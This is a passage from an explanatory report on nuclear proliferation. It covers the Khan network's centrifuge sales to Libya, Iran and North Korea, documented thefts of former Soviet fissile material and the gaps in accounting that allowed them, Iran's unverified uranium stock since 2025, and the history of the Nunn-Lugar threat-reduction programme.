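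| Later deliveries | 1997: 20 P-1s and parts for 200 more. 2000: two P-2s. From late 2002: P-2 parts without rotors | 1994–96: P-1 equipment. 1996: P-2 drawings | Other equipment, and training in Pakistan |
| Machines installed | Three unfinished P-1 cascades by April 2002 | 164 in March 2006, 2,952 by November 2007 | 2,000 by November 2010 |
| First enrichment | Never | Announced April 2006 | Announced September 2009 |
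| Time from first delivery | None in 12 years | 19 years | Roughly 10 to 19 years |

Before Libya bought any centrifuges from Khan, it had tried to develop its own. A foreign expert helped its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but by Libya's account they never got a machine to work. The 20 P-1 centrifuges that arrived in 1997 were already assembled, but Libya took more than three years to test one successfully, in October 2000. It then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. All three were still incomplete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons, and Libya says it never put uranium into any of them.

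The much larger P-2 order is weaker evidence of Libya's abilities, because no country could have built a working plant from what Libya had. The components began arriving in quantity only in December 2002, a year before Libya gave up the programme, and they included no rotating parts. Another consignment, of gas-handling equipment, never arrived, according to an earlier IAEA report.

Libya would also have run out of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger but could not convert it. Its one conversion plant, bought in modules from a Japanese company, could make only other uranium compounds. Libya assembled part of the plant and never ran it. In the mid-1980s four Libyan students went abroad for a year-long course in fluorine chemistry, which conversion requires, but stayed only three months. The network delivered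 about two tonnes of hexafluoride. This contained less than 10 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity, and no plant could have extracted all of it.

Iran's purchases look modest beside Libya's. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, says a handwritten page from 1987 discussed 2,000 centrifuges and a complete plant. But Iran maintains that it received only drawings and some components of two dismantled machines. It told the IAEA that it assigned three researchers to the project until 1993 and that they never asked the network for help. The second deal brought more equipment, most of which Libya had originally ordered. The parts were poor, and in 1996 the network gave Iran P-2 centrifuge drawings as compensation. Iran says it did nothing with them for six years because it hadn't yet mastered making centrifuges.

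Iran's P-1s finally passed their tests at the end of the 1990s. Iran then bought special steel and aluminium abroad, began making components in workshops that mostly belonged to its military industries, and chose Natanz as the site for a plant. The next delay was political. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that a pilot plant started up in June 2003 and shut down after Iran suspended enrichment that December. In February 2006 Iran began again with one machine, then cascades of 10 and 20. It completed a cascade of 164 in March and declared in April that it had enriched uranium to 3.6%, according to IAEA findings that the Acronym Institute published. So Iran barely tried for six of the 19 years, and for another two it had agreed to stop.

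Unlike Libya, Iran could make its own uranium hexafluoride gas. Its first tests used hexafluoride from China, according to an unnamed official cited in Arms Control Today's *IAEA Raises New Questions on Iran Program*. But Iran had also acquired conversion technology from a Chinese organisation, and by November 2007 its conversion plant had produced about 266 tonnes of uranium as hexafluoride. By then Iran had also installed eighteen centrifuge cascades, but it was feeding them less gas than inspectors expected for a plant of that design. In an estimate published by the Acronym Institute, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran still had significant technical problems running them.

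North Korea had told Hecker on each of his six previous trips that it was not enriching uranium. On 12 November 2010 its engineers took him to a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that he had visited in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel rods. He expected to see at most a few small cascades. He later wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he was "stunned" by the plant's size and sophistication. His hosts told him that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, that construction had started in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit, and that they had made every component in North Korea.

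The North Korean engineers would not let Hecker check whether the plant was running. They told him the rotors contained iron, and he concluded that the machines were most likely P-2s, because P-1 rotors are aluminium. The engineers gave the plant's capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year, or four per machine. This is plausible, since Albright and Hinderstein's figures for Libya imply five for a P-2. Hecker calculates that a plant of that capacity could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged the cascades.

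Hecker also says that cascades of this size normally take much longer to bring into full operation. A country building its first centrifuges could hardly have done it in 19 months, so the North Koreans had probably practised somewhere else. His greatest concern was that they had another plant, as large or larger, that nobody had found. If they did, they may have enriched uranium well before they announced it.

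### Skill that drawings leave out

One explanation for these outcomes is tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published the best-known version of this argument in 1995, and MacKenzie reprints it in *Knowing Machines*. They argue that written knowledge has never been enough to make a nuclear weapon, so each new programme has had to reinvent part of what earlier ones knew. Their argument is about weapon design, not enrichment.

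MacKenzie and Spinardi first point to the size of the original task. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory ended up with a technical staff of around 3,000, mostly because of practical engineering difficulties. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers from the 1980s, who had enormous computer models but still relied on judgement learned by working beside experienced colleagues.

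Attempts to copy an existing bomb are more relevant to the Khan network's customers. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and its attempted copy took five years, longer than the original. Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master the design it received from China. An American official said that having that design, like having a cake recipe, did not guarantee a good result on the first try.

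Better equipment has not removed the need for skilled people. In the 1980s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, instruments and software that the early programmes had to invent. It still lacked skilled people, and in 1991 it had neither a finished design nor enough enriched uranium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an example from the United States. Designers at Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. The tests failed partly because the designs were new, so they are only partial evidence that written knowledge is not enough.

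MacKenzie and Spinardi rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years" to design a bomb. Almost every programme they studied was making its fissile material at the same time, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. They also point out that a country can gain relevant skills outside a weapons programme, for example in a nuclear power industry. Dennis summarises that a lack of tacit knowledge slows programmes but doesn't stop them.

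The argument about bombs reasonably extends to centrifuges, which are also precise machines. Pakistan's own programme fits. Khan had worked among the Dutch engineers, his suppliers had already made the parts for Urenco, and his laboratory enriched uranium 21 months after he took charge. North Korea fits too. Hecker cites research by David Albright and Paul Brannan showing that North Korean specialists trained at Khan's laboratory. Until 1994, Iran had drawings and parts but little contact with experienced people, and it made little progress.

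If contact with skilled people were enough, Libya should have done better than Iran. It had a foreign expert on hand for about a decade, and the network later trained its staff and offered continuing help. But Libya seems to have lacked absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to take in outside knowledge and use it, which depends on what its members already know. A few trained technicians need machinists, chemists and electrical engineers around them. North Korea, which had run a reactor and separated plutonium for its bombs, had those specialists. Iran had universities and a military industry that could make components.

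Absorptive capacity is a circular explanation if the only evidence that a programme lacked it is that the programme failed. In Libya's case there is earlier evidence, because a Libyan official turned down Khan's offer in 1984 on the grounds that the country did not have the people to run such a programme, which was still true 16 years later.

### Management

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 17 dedicated attempts to build the bomb, meaning projects that had a clear commitment from the country's leaders. The first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the next ten had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. If technology were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster, because more of the science was public and more of the equipment was for sale.

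Hymans blames management. In his account, the early projects worked because scientists and engineers controlled their own work and took professional pride in it. Many later projects belonged to states he calls neopatrimonial, where one leader's wishes override the bureaucracy. Leaders there interfere in technical decisions, set people against each other and promote flatterers, and the more they want the bomb, the more they interfere. Foreign help can speed up a well-run project, but a badly run one may do worse with it because it cannot tell good suppliers from bad ones and comes to depend on them.

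Two of Hymans's cases support the mechanism. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. China was much poorer and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen with China's success, because he ran the project and protected its experts from Mao's politics.

Libya is Hymans's clearest example of a badly run programme among Khan's customers. He notes that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the P-2 parts had been in the country for about a year at most, and there was little point in unpacking them without rotors. Libya also took three years to test one ready-made P-1, which is better evidence, although a shortage of skilled people would explain the delay equally well.

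Iran's slow progress fits the theory, but it could also simply reflect how little effort went into a project with three researchers, however well or badly it was managed. Hymans suspects that Iran's best scientists did not want to build a bomb for the country's clerical rulers, but he admits that the evidence is circumstantial. The theory has more trouble explaining how Iran then went from one cascade to eighteen in 20 months under the same political system, and has since enriched uranium to 60%.

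North Korea is the hardest case for Hymans's argument. Few governments are run more personally, yet by 2010 it had tested two bombs and built an enrichment plant that looked modern. Hymans allows that such states can succeed slowly, and Hecker thinks North Korea's enrichment work may have begun in the 1970s or 1980s, which would make its progress slow. Someone may have sheltered its engineers, as Nie sheltered China's, but outsiders know too little about how the programme works to say.

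### Whether states needed the network at all

Both of these arguments assume that centrifuges are hard to build. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, disputes this in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In an interview with MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that technology had once been a barrier but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

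Governments had reached similar conclusions in secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* describes a declassified report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US atomic energy authorities. The report found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need help from more experienced countries to build one quickly.

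If Kemp is right, supply controls mostly delay a weapons program, because a determined state can learn to make the goods that other governments stop it from importing. Kemp therefore wants policy to concentrate on why states want the bomb.

Iran provides some support for this. In 2002 it hired a private company to build a modified P-2 centrifuge. The owner told inspectors that he could find all the raw materials and minor items in Iran except bearings, oils and magnets. He bought 150 magnets abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. That probably held back the P-2, but it did not stop Iran from filling Natanz with P-1s.

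Kemp's argument does not readily explain why Iran, which had a proven design, needed more than a decade to make a reliable centrifuge. One possible explanation is that Iran hardly tried at first. Another is that the P-1 is a later and more complicated design than the centrifuge Kemp has in mind, so copying it with poor parts may have been a bad way to begin. As for Libya, Kemp told MIT News that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Hymans nearly agrees, but he thinks most developing countries have this problem, while Kemp thinks only a small subset do.

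The record of countries that built centrifuges alone may also make the average buyer look more capable than it was. MIT News lists Italy and Sweden among those countries, and a small team in Sweden could draw on a whole engineering industry that a small team in Libya could not. Contrary to Kemp, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea turned to foreign procurement because they lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves. Buying does not prove that they had to, since it may just have looked quicker. But because Libya, Iran and North Korea all bought from Khan, none of them is a clean test of whether a developing country could have managed without him.

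### How much time the network saved

The network saved Libya no time, because Libya never got as far as enriching uranium. If the full P-2 order had arrived, it could have spared Libya many years of development work that it showed no sign of being able to do alone. Libya would still not have been self-sufficient, even with the workshop for spare parts. Dennis argues that it would have continued to depend on its supplier for the skills it lacked.

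The best guess is that Khan's network saved Iran several years, but the evidence would fit anything from almost nothing to more than a decade. Two facts suggest a larger saving. The network gave Iran a proven machine to copy and a later one to develop, and Iran turned to the black market only after failing to buy most other nuclear fuel technology abroad. Other facts suggest a smaller one. Iran left the first drawings with three researchers and the second set unused, and the poor-quality parts it received may have delayed it. Iran might also have enriched uranium before 2006 without Khan's help if it had begun a serious effort on a simpler machine in 1987. The Union Carbide study supports the idea that foreign help speeds up a programme, but it does not show how much time Iran saved.

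North Korea probably saved several years too, perhaps more than Iran, because its specialists trained at a laboratory that was already running centrifuges. Hecker believes it did not try to speed up its enrichment work until it dealt with Khan in the 1990s. The estimate for North Korea is the least certain of the three because it depends on when the country began, how many machines Khan sent and when it first enriched uranium, none of which outsiders know with confidence. Hecker also describes suspicious purchases, particularly from Chinese companies, so other suppliers may have saved North Korea some of that time.

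## How weapons-usable material has been stolen since 1991

In 1992 a Russian engineer stole 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium by carrying it home in his pocket, a few dozen grams at a time. He was one of several insiders who stole highly enriched uranium or plutonium from former Soviet sites in the 1990s. The authorities recovered most of the material they know was stolen, and there is no public evidence that any of it reached a buyer who could have made a weapon. It is much harder to estimate how much was stolen without their knowledge.

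### Why Soviet controls failed

The Soviet Union protected its fissile material mainly by controlling people. Much of the nuclear industry was in closed cities, which outsiders could not enter without a permit. Armed guards surrounded the sites, the KGB watched the staff, and a thief could expect severe punishment. The work was also well paid. Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who took the 1.5 kg, worked at the Luch institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. In a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong), he said that whole families worked there and that before the economy collapsed, nobody thought of stealing uranium because it was not something you could sell.

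These controls were much weaker against insiders. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* describes a naval base near Murmansk where a guard watched the alarms around the clock and the defences could repel an attack, but little would stop an insider's theft. Ewell's *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* (1998) mentions sites that kept their material accounts in handwritten ledgers, and some where the physical protection was a rusty padlock on an old gate.

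*Why We Still Need to Cooperate with Russia on Nuclear Security* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016) reports that after 1991 guards went unpaid for months, some deserted, and sites that could not pay their electricity bills lost their alarms and cameras. The paper argues for renewed cooperation between the United States and Russia and doesn't name the sites, but Smirnov described the same financial pressure on staff. Prices rose every week in 1992 and his salary did not keep up. He hoped to sell the uranium for about $500, two years' pay, and spend it on a refrigerator, a stove and repairs to his flat.

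### What the books can miss

Material accountancy is meant to detect theft by insiders. A plant measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and any discrepancy is either a loss or a measurement error. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kg of material a year and measures it to within 0.5%. Its total could be off by as much as 5 kg, so if 5 kg appears to be missing, the plant cannot tell whether someone stole it. For plutonium, 5 kg is more than half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

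More frequent checks make a quick theft easier to detect. If the same plant checks its inventory every month, it handles about 83 kg between checks and the possible error falls to about 0.4 kg, so a sudden loss of 5 kg would be obvious. But a thief who takes 0.4 kg every month has about 5 kg by the end of the year. To catch him, somebody has to add up the monthly discrepancies and notice that they consistently show a loss, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

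Smirnov exploited this weakness. He weighed and recorded the uranium himself, and he knew that Luch wrote off around 3% as "irretrievable loss" in processing. By working carefully, he could keep about 1% and stay within the allowance. Between May and September 1992, he filled small vials while his colleagues were out smoking and emptied them into a jar on his balcony. The exits had no radiation detectors. If his percentages are right, he handled about 150 kg of uranium in those months.

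He stopped at 1,538 g, partly because he had read in a newspaper about thieves who took 1,200 g, and he thought a similar amount would be enough. In October he set off for Moscow to find a buyer. On the platform at Podolsk he met some neighbours who had stolen batteries from their factory, and the police who came to arrest them searched him as well. A court gave him three years' probation.

### The documented thefts

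*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists 18 incidents involving HEU or plutonium from the former Soviet Union between 1991 and 2001. The table gives the main ones, with some details from Ewell.

| Place and date | Material | Who had it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luch institute, Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg of HEU at 90% | Smirnov, an engineer there | Police stopped him by chance |
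| Andreeva Guba naval base, July 1993 | 1.8 kg of HEU at 36% | Two thieves, later jailed for four and five years | Security forces found fuel rods missing |
| Sevmorput shipyard, Murmansk, November 1993 | 4.5 kg of HEU at 20% | A naval officer and accomplices | A shipyard worker told the authorities |
| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g of plutonium-239 in mixed-oxide fuel | Three brokers; thief unknown | German sting |
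| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg of HEU at 87.7% | A group including a former Russian nuclear worker | Anonymous tip about a parked car |
| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg of HEU at 21%, taken in May 1994 | Three suspects, one from the Elektrostal fuel plant | Russian sting |
| Sukhumi, Georgia, between 1992 and 1997 | About 2 kg of HEU at 90% | Unknown | Inspectors could not find it in 1997 |
| Batumi, Georgia, April 2000 | 920 g of HEU at 30% | Four suspects | Georgian police arrested them |

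In the Murmansk case, the officer's brother worked at the shipyard and had told him that the fuel was poorly guarded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. The thieves hid the fuel in a garage. Seven months later, a brother of one of the suspects asked a colleague to help find a buyer, and the colleague reported it. The Prague group also failed to sell its uranium. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says that the group brought the uranium in by train and spent about six months trying to sell it.

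Later seizures in Georgia and Moldova were much smaller, but some of the uranium was close to weapon-grade. In 2003 Georgian border guards caught Garik Dadayan, an Armenian, with about 170 g of HEU enriched to roughly 89%. In 2006 undercover police in Tbilisi arrested a Russian trader, Oleg Khinsagov, with about 80 g of similar enrichment. In 2010 two Armenians took 18 g to Tbilisi by train, in a lead-lined cigarette box, to sell to an undercover policeman. They had reportedly got it from Dadayan. In 2011 police seized about 4 g more in a sting in Moldova's capital. Khinsagov and the Moldovan sellers both claimed they could supply kilograms, but nobody has found that material.

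### Stings and real buyers

Potter and Sokova's table describes only three of the ten cases from 1992 to 1995 as stings: Munich, Moscow and a seizure of less than a gram in Landshut, Germany. They nevertheless write that the purchasers in most of the early cases were undercover agents. Informants exposed two other cases, and police discovered two more while investigating something else. About 150 g of HEU was found in a Lithuanian bank vault, inside a shipment of beryllium, and Russia reported an arrest in St Petersburg but gave few details. Andreeva Guba was the only case in which anyone noticed that material was missing before it appeared somewhere else.

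The Munich sting shows why undercover cases need separate treatment. German agents offered $260 million for four kilograms of plutonium, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*, and a courier flew to Munich from Moscow with 363 grams. The plutonium was real, so someone had access to it, but the demand came from the German state. Russian officials accused Western agents of creating an artificial market. Germans were angry that their intelligence service had let plutonium travel on a passenger flight, and parliament investigated. Ewell suggests that the service may have pursued later leads less eagerly because of this.

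The public record contains no case of weapons-usable material reaching a buyer able to use it. Most of the early thieves had no buyer. Smirnov planned to walk around Moscow, read the nameplates of foreign and Russian firms and drop hints. Traders in less dangerous material found customers. In the mid-1990s a ring in Kazakhstan stole 146 kg of low-enriched uranium, along with other metals, and sold its goods to a group in Siberia. Russian security services watched that group sell radioactive material to a Turkish and a Korean citizen before arresting its members.

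### How much nobody has found

Nobody knows what share of thefts are discovered, so the total can't be calculated from the known cases. Ten known cases would mean 20 thefts if half are discovered, but 100 if a tenth are. The known cases are probably not typical either. Many thieves were caught because they had to ask around for a buyer, which a thief who already had one would not need to do.

Potter and Sokova found no confirmed case of smuggling weapons-usable material from the region between mid-1995 and 1998, except possibly the loss at Sukhumi. To explain the lull, Ewell suggests that American-funded security upgrades, which grew quickly from 1995, may have reduced thefts, or that smugglers may have become better at hiding them. Her evidence that skilled smuggling was possible comes from other materials. The director of an isotope factory at Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex, had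 his staff falsify customs papers and exported radioactive iridium for at least two years. The scheme was discovered only because one shipment went through St Petersburg, where the inspectors were more experienced. Iridium is useless for a bomb, but HEU gives off less radiation, so it would have been harder to detect.

Thieves can also hide stolen material for years. In 1992 a guard and his accomplices stole a 280 kg fuel assembly from the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania and buried part of it to sell later. Pieces were still turning up in 1997. Some stolen HEU could still be buried in the same way, and it would remain usable.

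A small seizure may be a sample from a larger stock. The uranium seized in Landshut weighed 0.8 g, but its enrichment matched that of the 2.7 kg police found in Prague six months later. This makes it harder to dismiss claims by sellers in Georgia and Moldova that they had more material, though someone selling 80 g has good reason to exaggerate his supply.

Sukhumi is the best evidence that a theft can go undetected for years. The institute there closed during the war in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and Russian inspectors did not return until 1997. They found the site abandoned and the HEU in its 1992 inventory gone. An official of the institute later said that only 655 g had been lost and that it had turned up in Poland. He then said that the 655 g was only his laboratory's share. Neither Georgia nor Poland has confirmed any recovery.

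The total number of thefts is unclear from official records. In 1999 a Russian ministry official spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material, and a year later a deputy minister spoke of at least 23 attempts in ten years. Other officials had denied that anyone had stolen weapons-usable material. Some reports may be made up. In December 1998 the security service in Chelyabinsk announced that it had stopped workers from stealing 18.5 kg of nuclear material, which a ministry official later said was HEU. The announcement came two days before the security services' annual holiday, no trial followed, and some Russian researchers suspect that the local branch wanted to impress Moscow.

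Potter and Sokova's list adds up to over 42 kg, while the IAEA's confirmed cases for 1993–2001 come to 8.73 kg. Much of the difference is the Chelyabinsk material, which never left the site. The rest of the HEU on the list contained only about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a "significant quantity", the IAEA's threshold for a single bomb. The plutonium came to less than 400 g. Even combined, this known material would not meet the threshold. Outside estimates of Russia's stock are too rough to show whether more is missing.

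### The claims about suitcase bombs

The best-known claim of lost Soviet weapons came from Alexander Lebed, a general who had served for a few months in 1996 as secretary of Russia's Security Council. In 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that Russia could not find 84 of its 132 suitcase-sized nuclear bombs. That September he said on American television that more than 100 out of 250 were missing. Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, supported part of the story, saying that the KGB had ordered such weapons for itself, which would explain why the defence ministry had no record of them. The Russian government denied that any weapon was missing.

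Small portable Soviet weapons quite likely existed, since the United States built some too, but the evidence that any went missing is weak. Lebed's numbers changed within months, and in nearly 30 years no missing weapon has turned up in a seizure, a sale or an attack. An incomplete inventory seems the most likely explanation for his claim. He lost his post before his search was complete, so he may have counted weapons as missing when his staff had not yet traced them. Such weapons need regular maintenance, and one lost in 1991 would probably no longer work as designed. Its fissile material would still be usable, however, so a missing weapon would still be dangerous.

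### What the trafficking database shows

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is the main international record, but it covers far more than bomb material. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 had unclear intent and 3,147 were probably innocent, such as a medical source thrown out with scrap metal. Only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

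States reported 236 incidents to the IAEA in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to late reports of earlier incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had nothing to report, or may not have looked carefully. The IAEA's database also lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of them during transport, but most of the missing material is industrial and medical sources, so these figures are weak evidence of how someone would steal highly enriched uranium today.

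The counts of trafficking incidents involving HEU and plutonium are small and not quite consistent. The IAEA counted 18 from 1993 to 2004. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives 12 with enriched uranium and two with plutonium from 1993 to 2019. The second period includes the first, so the agency has probably changed what it counts. The agency also dates the last seizure of a kilogram or more to 1994, but Potter and Sokova list two later ones, the Moscow seizure in 1995 and one of 3.7 kg in 2000 that only Russia's nuclear regulator reported.

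Recent cases look much like the old ones. The IAEA recorded three incidents in 2024 that were probably trafficking or malicious use, and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, notes that none involved HEU or plutonium. In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom American prosecutors describe as a yakuza leader, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to traffic nuclear material from Myanmar. His samples contained small amounts of weapons-grade plutonium, whose origin is unclear because Myanmar has no known plutonium production. His supposed customer was an undercover American agent posing as an arms dealer with a contact in Iran.

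### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Inspectors have not seen Iran's HEU since Israel's attacks began on 13 June 2025. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that its last figure, 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, is an estimate for the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and calculated the other 8 kg from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past operation. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks.

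| Subject | What the IAEA can say |
|---|---|
| HEU stock | An estimate for 13 June 2025; nothing on its size, composition or whereabouts since |
| Tunnels at Isfahan | Uranium enriched to 20% and 60% was stored there; satellite images showed regular traffic at an entrance in early 2026 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025; inspectors have never visited and do not know exactly where it is |
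| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops that make them since February 2021 |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspected in June and September 2026 |

The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of Iran's HEU survived the bombing, according to a Reuters story that ThePrint carried in February 2026. They base this on intelligence and satellite pictures, but a picture of vehicles at a tunnel entrance cannot show whether they are carrying uranium out, clearing rubble or bringing supplies for the guards. The IAEA also said in its November report that it did not know whether Iran's new enrichment plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

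Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement that November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Iran now says that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and it worries that others will misuse what inspectors learn. It has an obvious reason to hide the uranium from governments that might bomb it, but that also means hiding it from the inspectors. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had already said in September 2026 that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason for inspectors to stay away (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

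The IAEA has not reported any diversion or theft of the material, but it says it cannot verify that none occurred. The uranium may still be in the tunnels, the government may have moved it, or an insider may have taken some in the confusion of two wars. If a full inspection finds a few kilograms missing, inspectors may be unable to tell whether they were stolen, because the bombing could have destroyed or scattered part of the stock.

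## How the Nunn-Lugar programme secured Soviet weapons, material and scientists

From 1992 the United States paid to fix some of the weaknesses that made Soviet nuclear material easy to steal. The programme is named after Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. By 2012 it had cost more than $13 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Some of that money made theft harder, but a large part went on destroying missiles, which were unlikely targets for theft.

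### The 1991 law

In August 1991 hardline Soviet leaders detained Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea for three days. Nunn flew to Moscow as soon as the coup failed and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept command of the nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev did not answer. The story comes from *The Nunn-Lugar Vision*, an admiring history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded.

The senators' first attempt to find money in the defence budget met fierce opposition. They then invited colleagues to hear visiting Russians and American experts describe what could happen to the weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8, and President George H.W. Bush signed it on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ended. The law let the Pentagon use $400 million of its existing budget to help destroy nuclear and chemical weapons, to move and store them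 safely until they were destroyed, and to stop them spreading.

Opponents called the programme foreign aid and argued that if Americans paid to guard and dismantle old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. Senator Joe Biden replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves." Congress never settled the argument, and it came up again whenever the programme needed money.

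Spending began slowly because three American departments had to agree on what to do, and the United States could not spend anything in a former Soviet state until the two governments had signed an umbrella agreement on customs, taxes and the legal status of American staff. Russia signed one in June 1992. The Pentagon spent so little in the first year that Congress had to extend the department's authority to use the money. Spending rose sharply under the Clinton administration, and from 1996 the departments of Energy and State had their own budgets for the work. The Pentagon's share stayed between $300 million and $525 million a year until 2012, and the total for all three departments reached about $1 billion.

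The table shows what the main kinds of work cost and produced. The costs come from the Congressional Research Service and most of the results from an October 2012 NTI scorecard. The row on guarding nuclear material comes from Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 study of that part of the programme.

| Work | American spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines | About $2.4 billion, 1993–2012 | 902 land-based and 684 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 33 submarines |
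| Moving warheads by rail | $409 million, 1992–2011 | 590 trainloads |
| Guarding warhead stores | $832 million, 1995–2010 | Better security at 24 sites |
| Storing material from dismantled warheads | $484 million, 1992–2001 | 26,000 containers and a storehouse at Mayak |
| Guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Over $1 billion by 2005 | Less than half the material adequately secured by then |
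| Science centre in Moscow | About $220 million, 1994–2009 | Grants to more than 70,000 scientists, with other donors |

The first row measures how far the programme reduced Russia's ability to attack the United States. The other rows are more relevant to leakage, but they mostly count trains, containers and fences, and none measures how much less likely a theft became.

### Bringing the warheads back to Russia

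*With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), an official history from the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, estimates that the Soviet Union left behind about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had thousands between them. One Soviet rocket army, headquartered in Ukraine, had over 1,300 warheads, more than the strategic forces of Britain, France and China combined.

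In 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all their Soviet warheads to Russia. The United States supplied armoured blankets to protect the warheads from attack on the way, containers to hold them, better railway wagons and equipment for dealing with an accident. Belarus was the last of the three to finish, in 1996, which left Russia as the only former Soviet state with warheads to guard.

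It is hard to say how much of this the American money achieved. The Clinton administration and some outside analysts thought that the offer of aid gave the three states a reason to cooperate. But Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin had already committed to bringing the shorter-range weapons back to Russia. Ukraine also received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, though Russia later broke its assurances by invading. The aid was one of several reasons for the transfer, and probably made it quicker and safer.

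The Pentagon went on paying for trains that carried warheads within Russia from military bases to central stores or dismantling plants. It helped move 1,000 to 1,500 warheads a year. The trains stopped between November 2004 and May 2005, while the two governments argued over how much Russia had to tell the Americans about each shipment.

### Destroying missiles and submarines

More than half of the Pentagon's money for the programme went on destroying weapons and their delivery systems. American contractors and equipment helped cut up submarines, empty missile silos and dismantle bombers. By October 2012 the programme had deactivated 7,610 of the 13,300 warheads that the Soviet Union had declared.

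A deactivated warhead has been removed from its missile or bomber, but it still contains plutonium and uranium, which remain usable even after the warhead is dismantled. So dismantling weapons gave Russia more material to store. The Pentagon paid for a fortified storehouse at the Mayak complex that could hold the material from 25,000 warheads. It was finished in December 2003 but stood empty until July 2006. The United States wanted proof that the material stored there came from warheads, and the two countries had still not agreed on how to prove this when the first material arrived.

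Critics also complained that the programme wasted money. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of liquid missile fuel. In 2002 Russia revealed that it had used the fuel to launch rockets into space, leaving none to dispose of.

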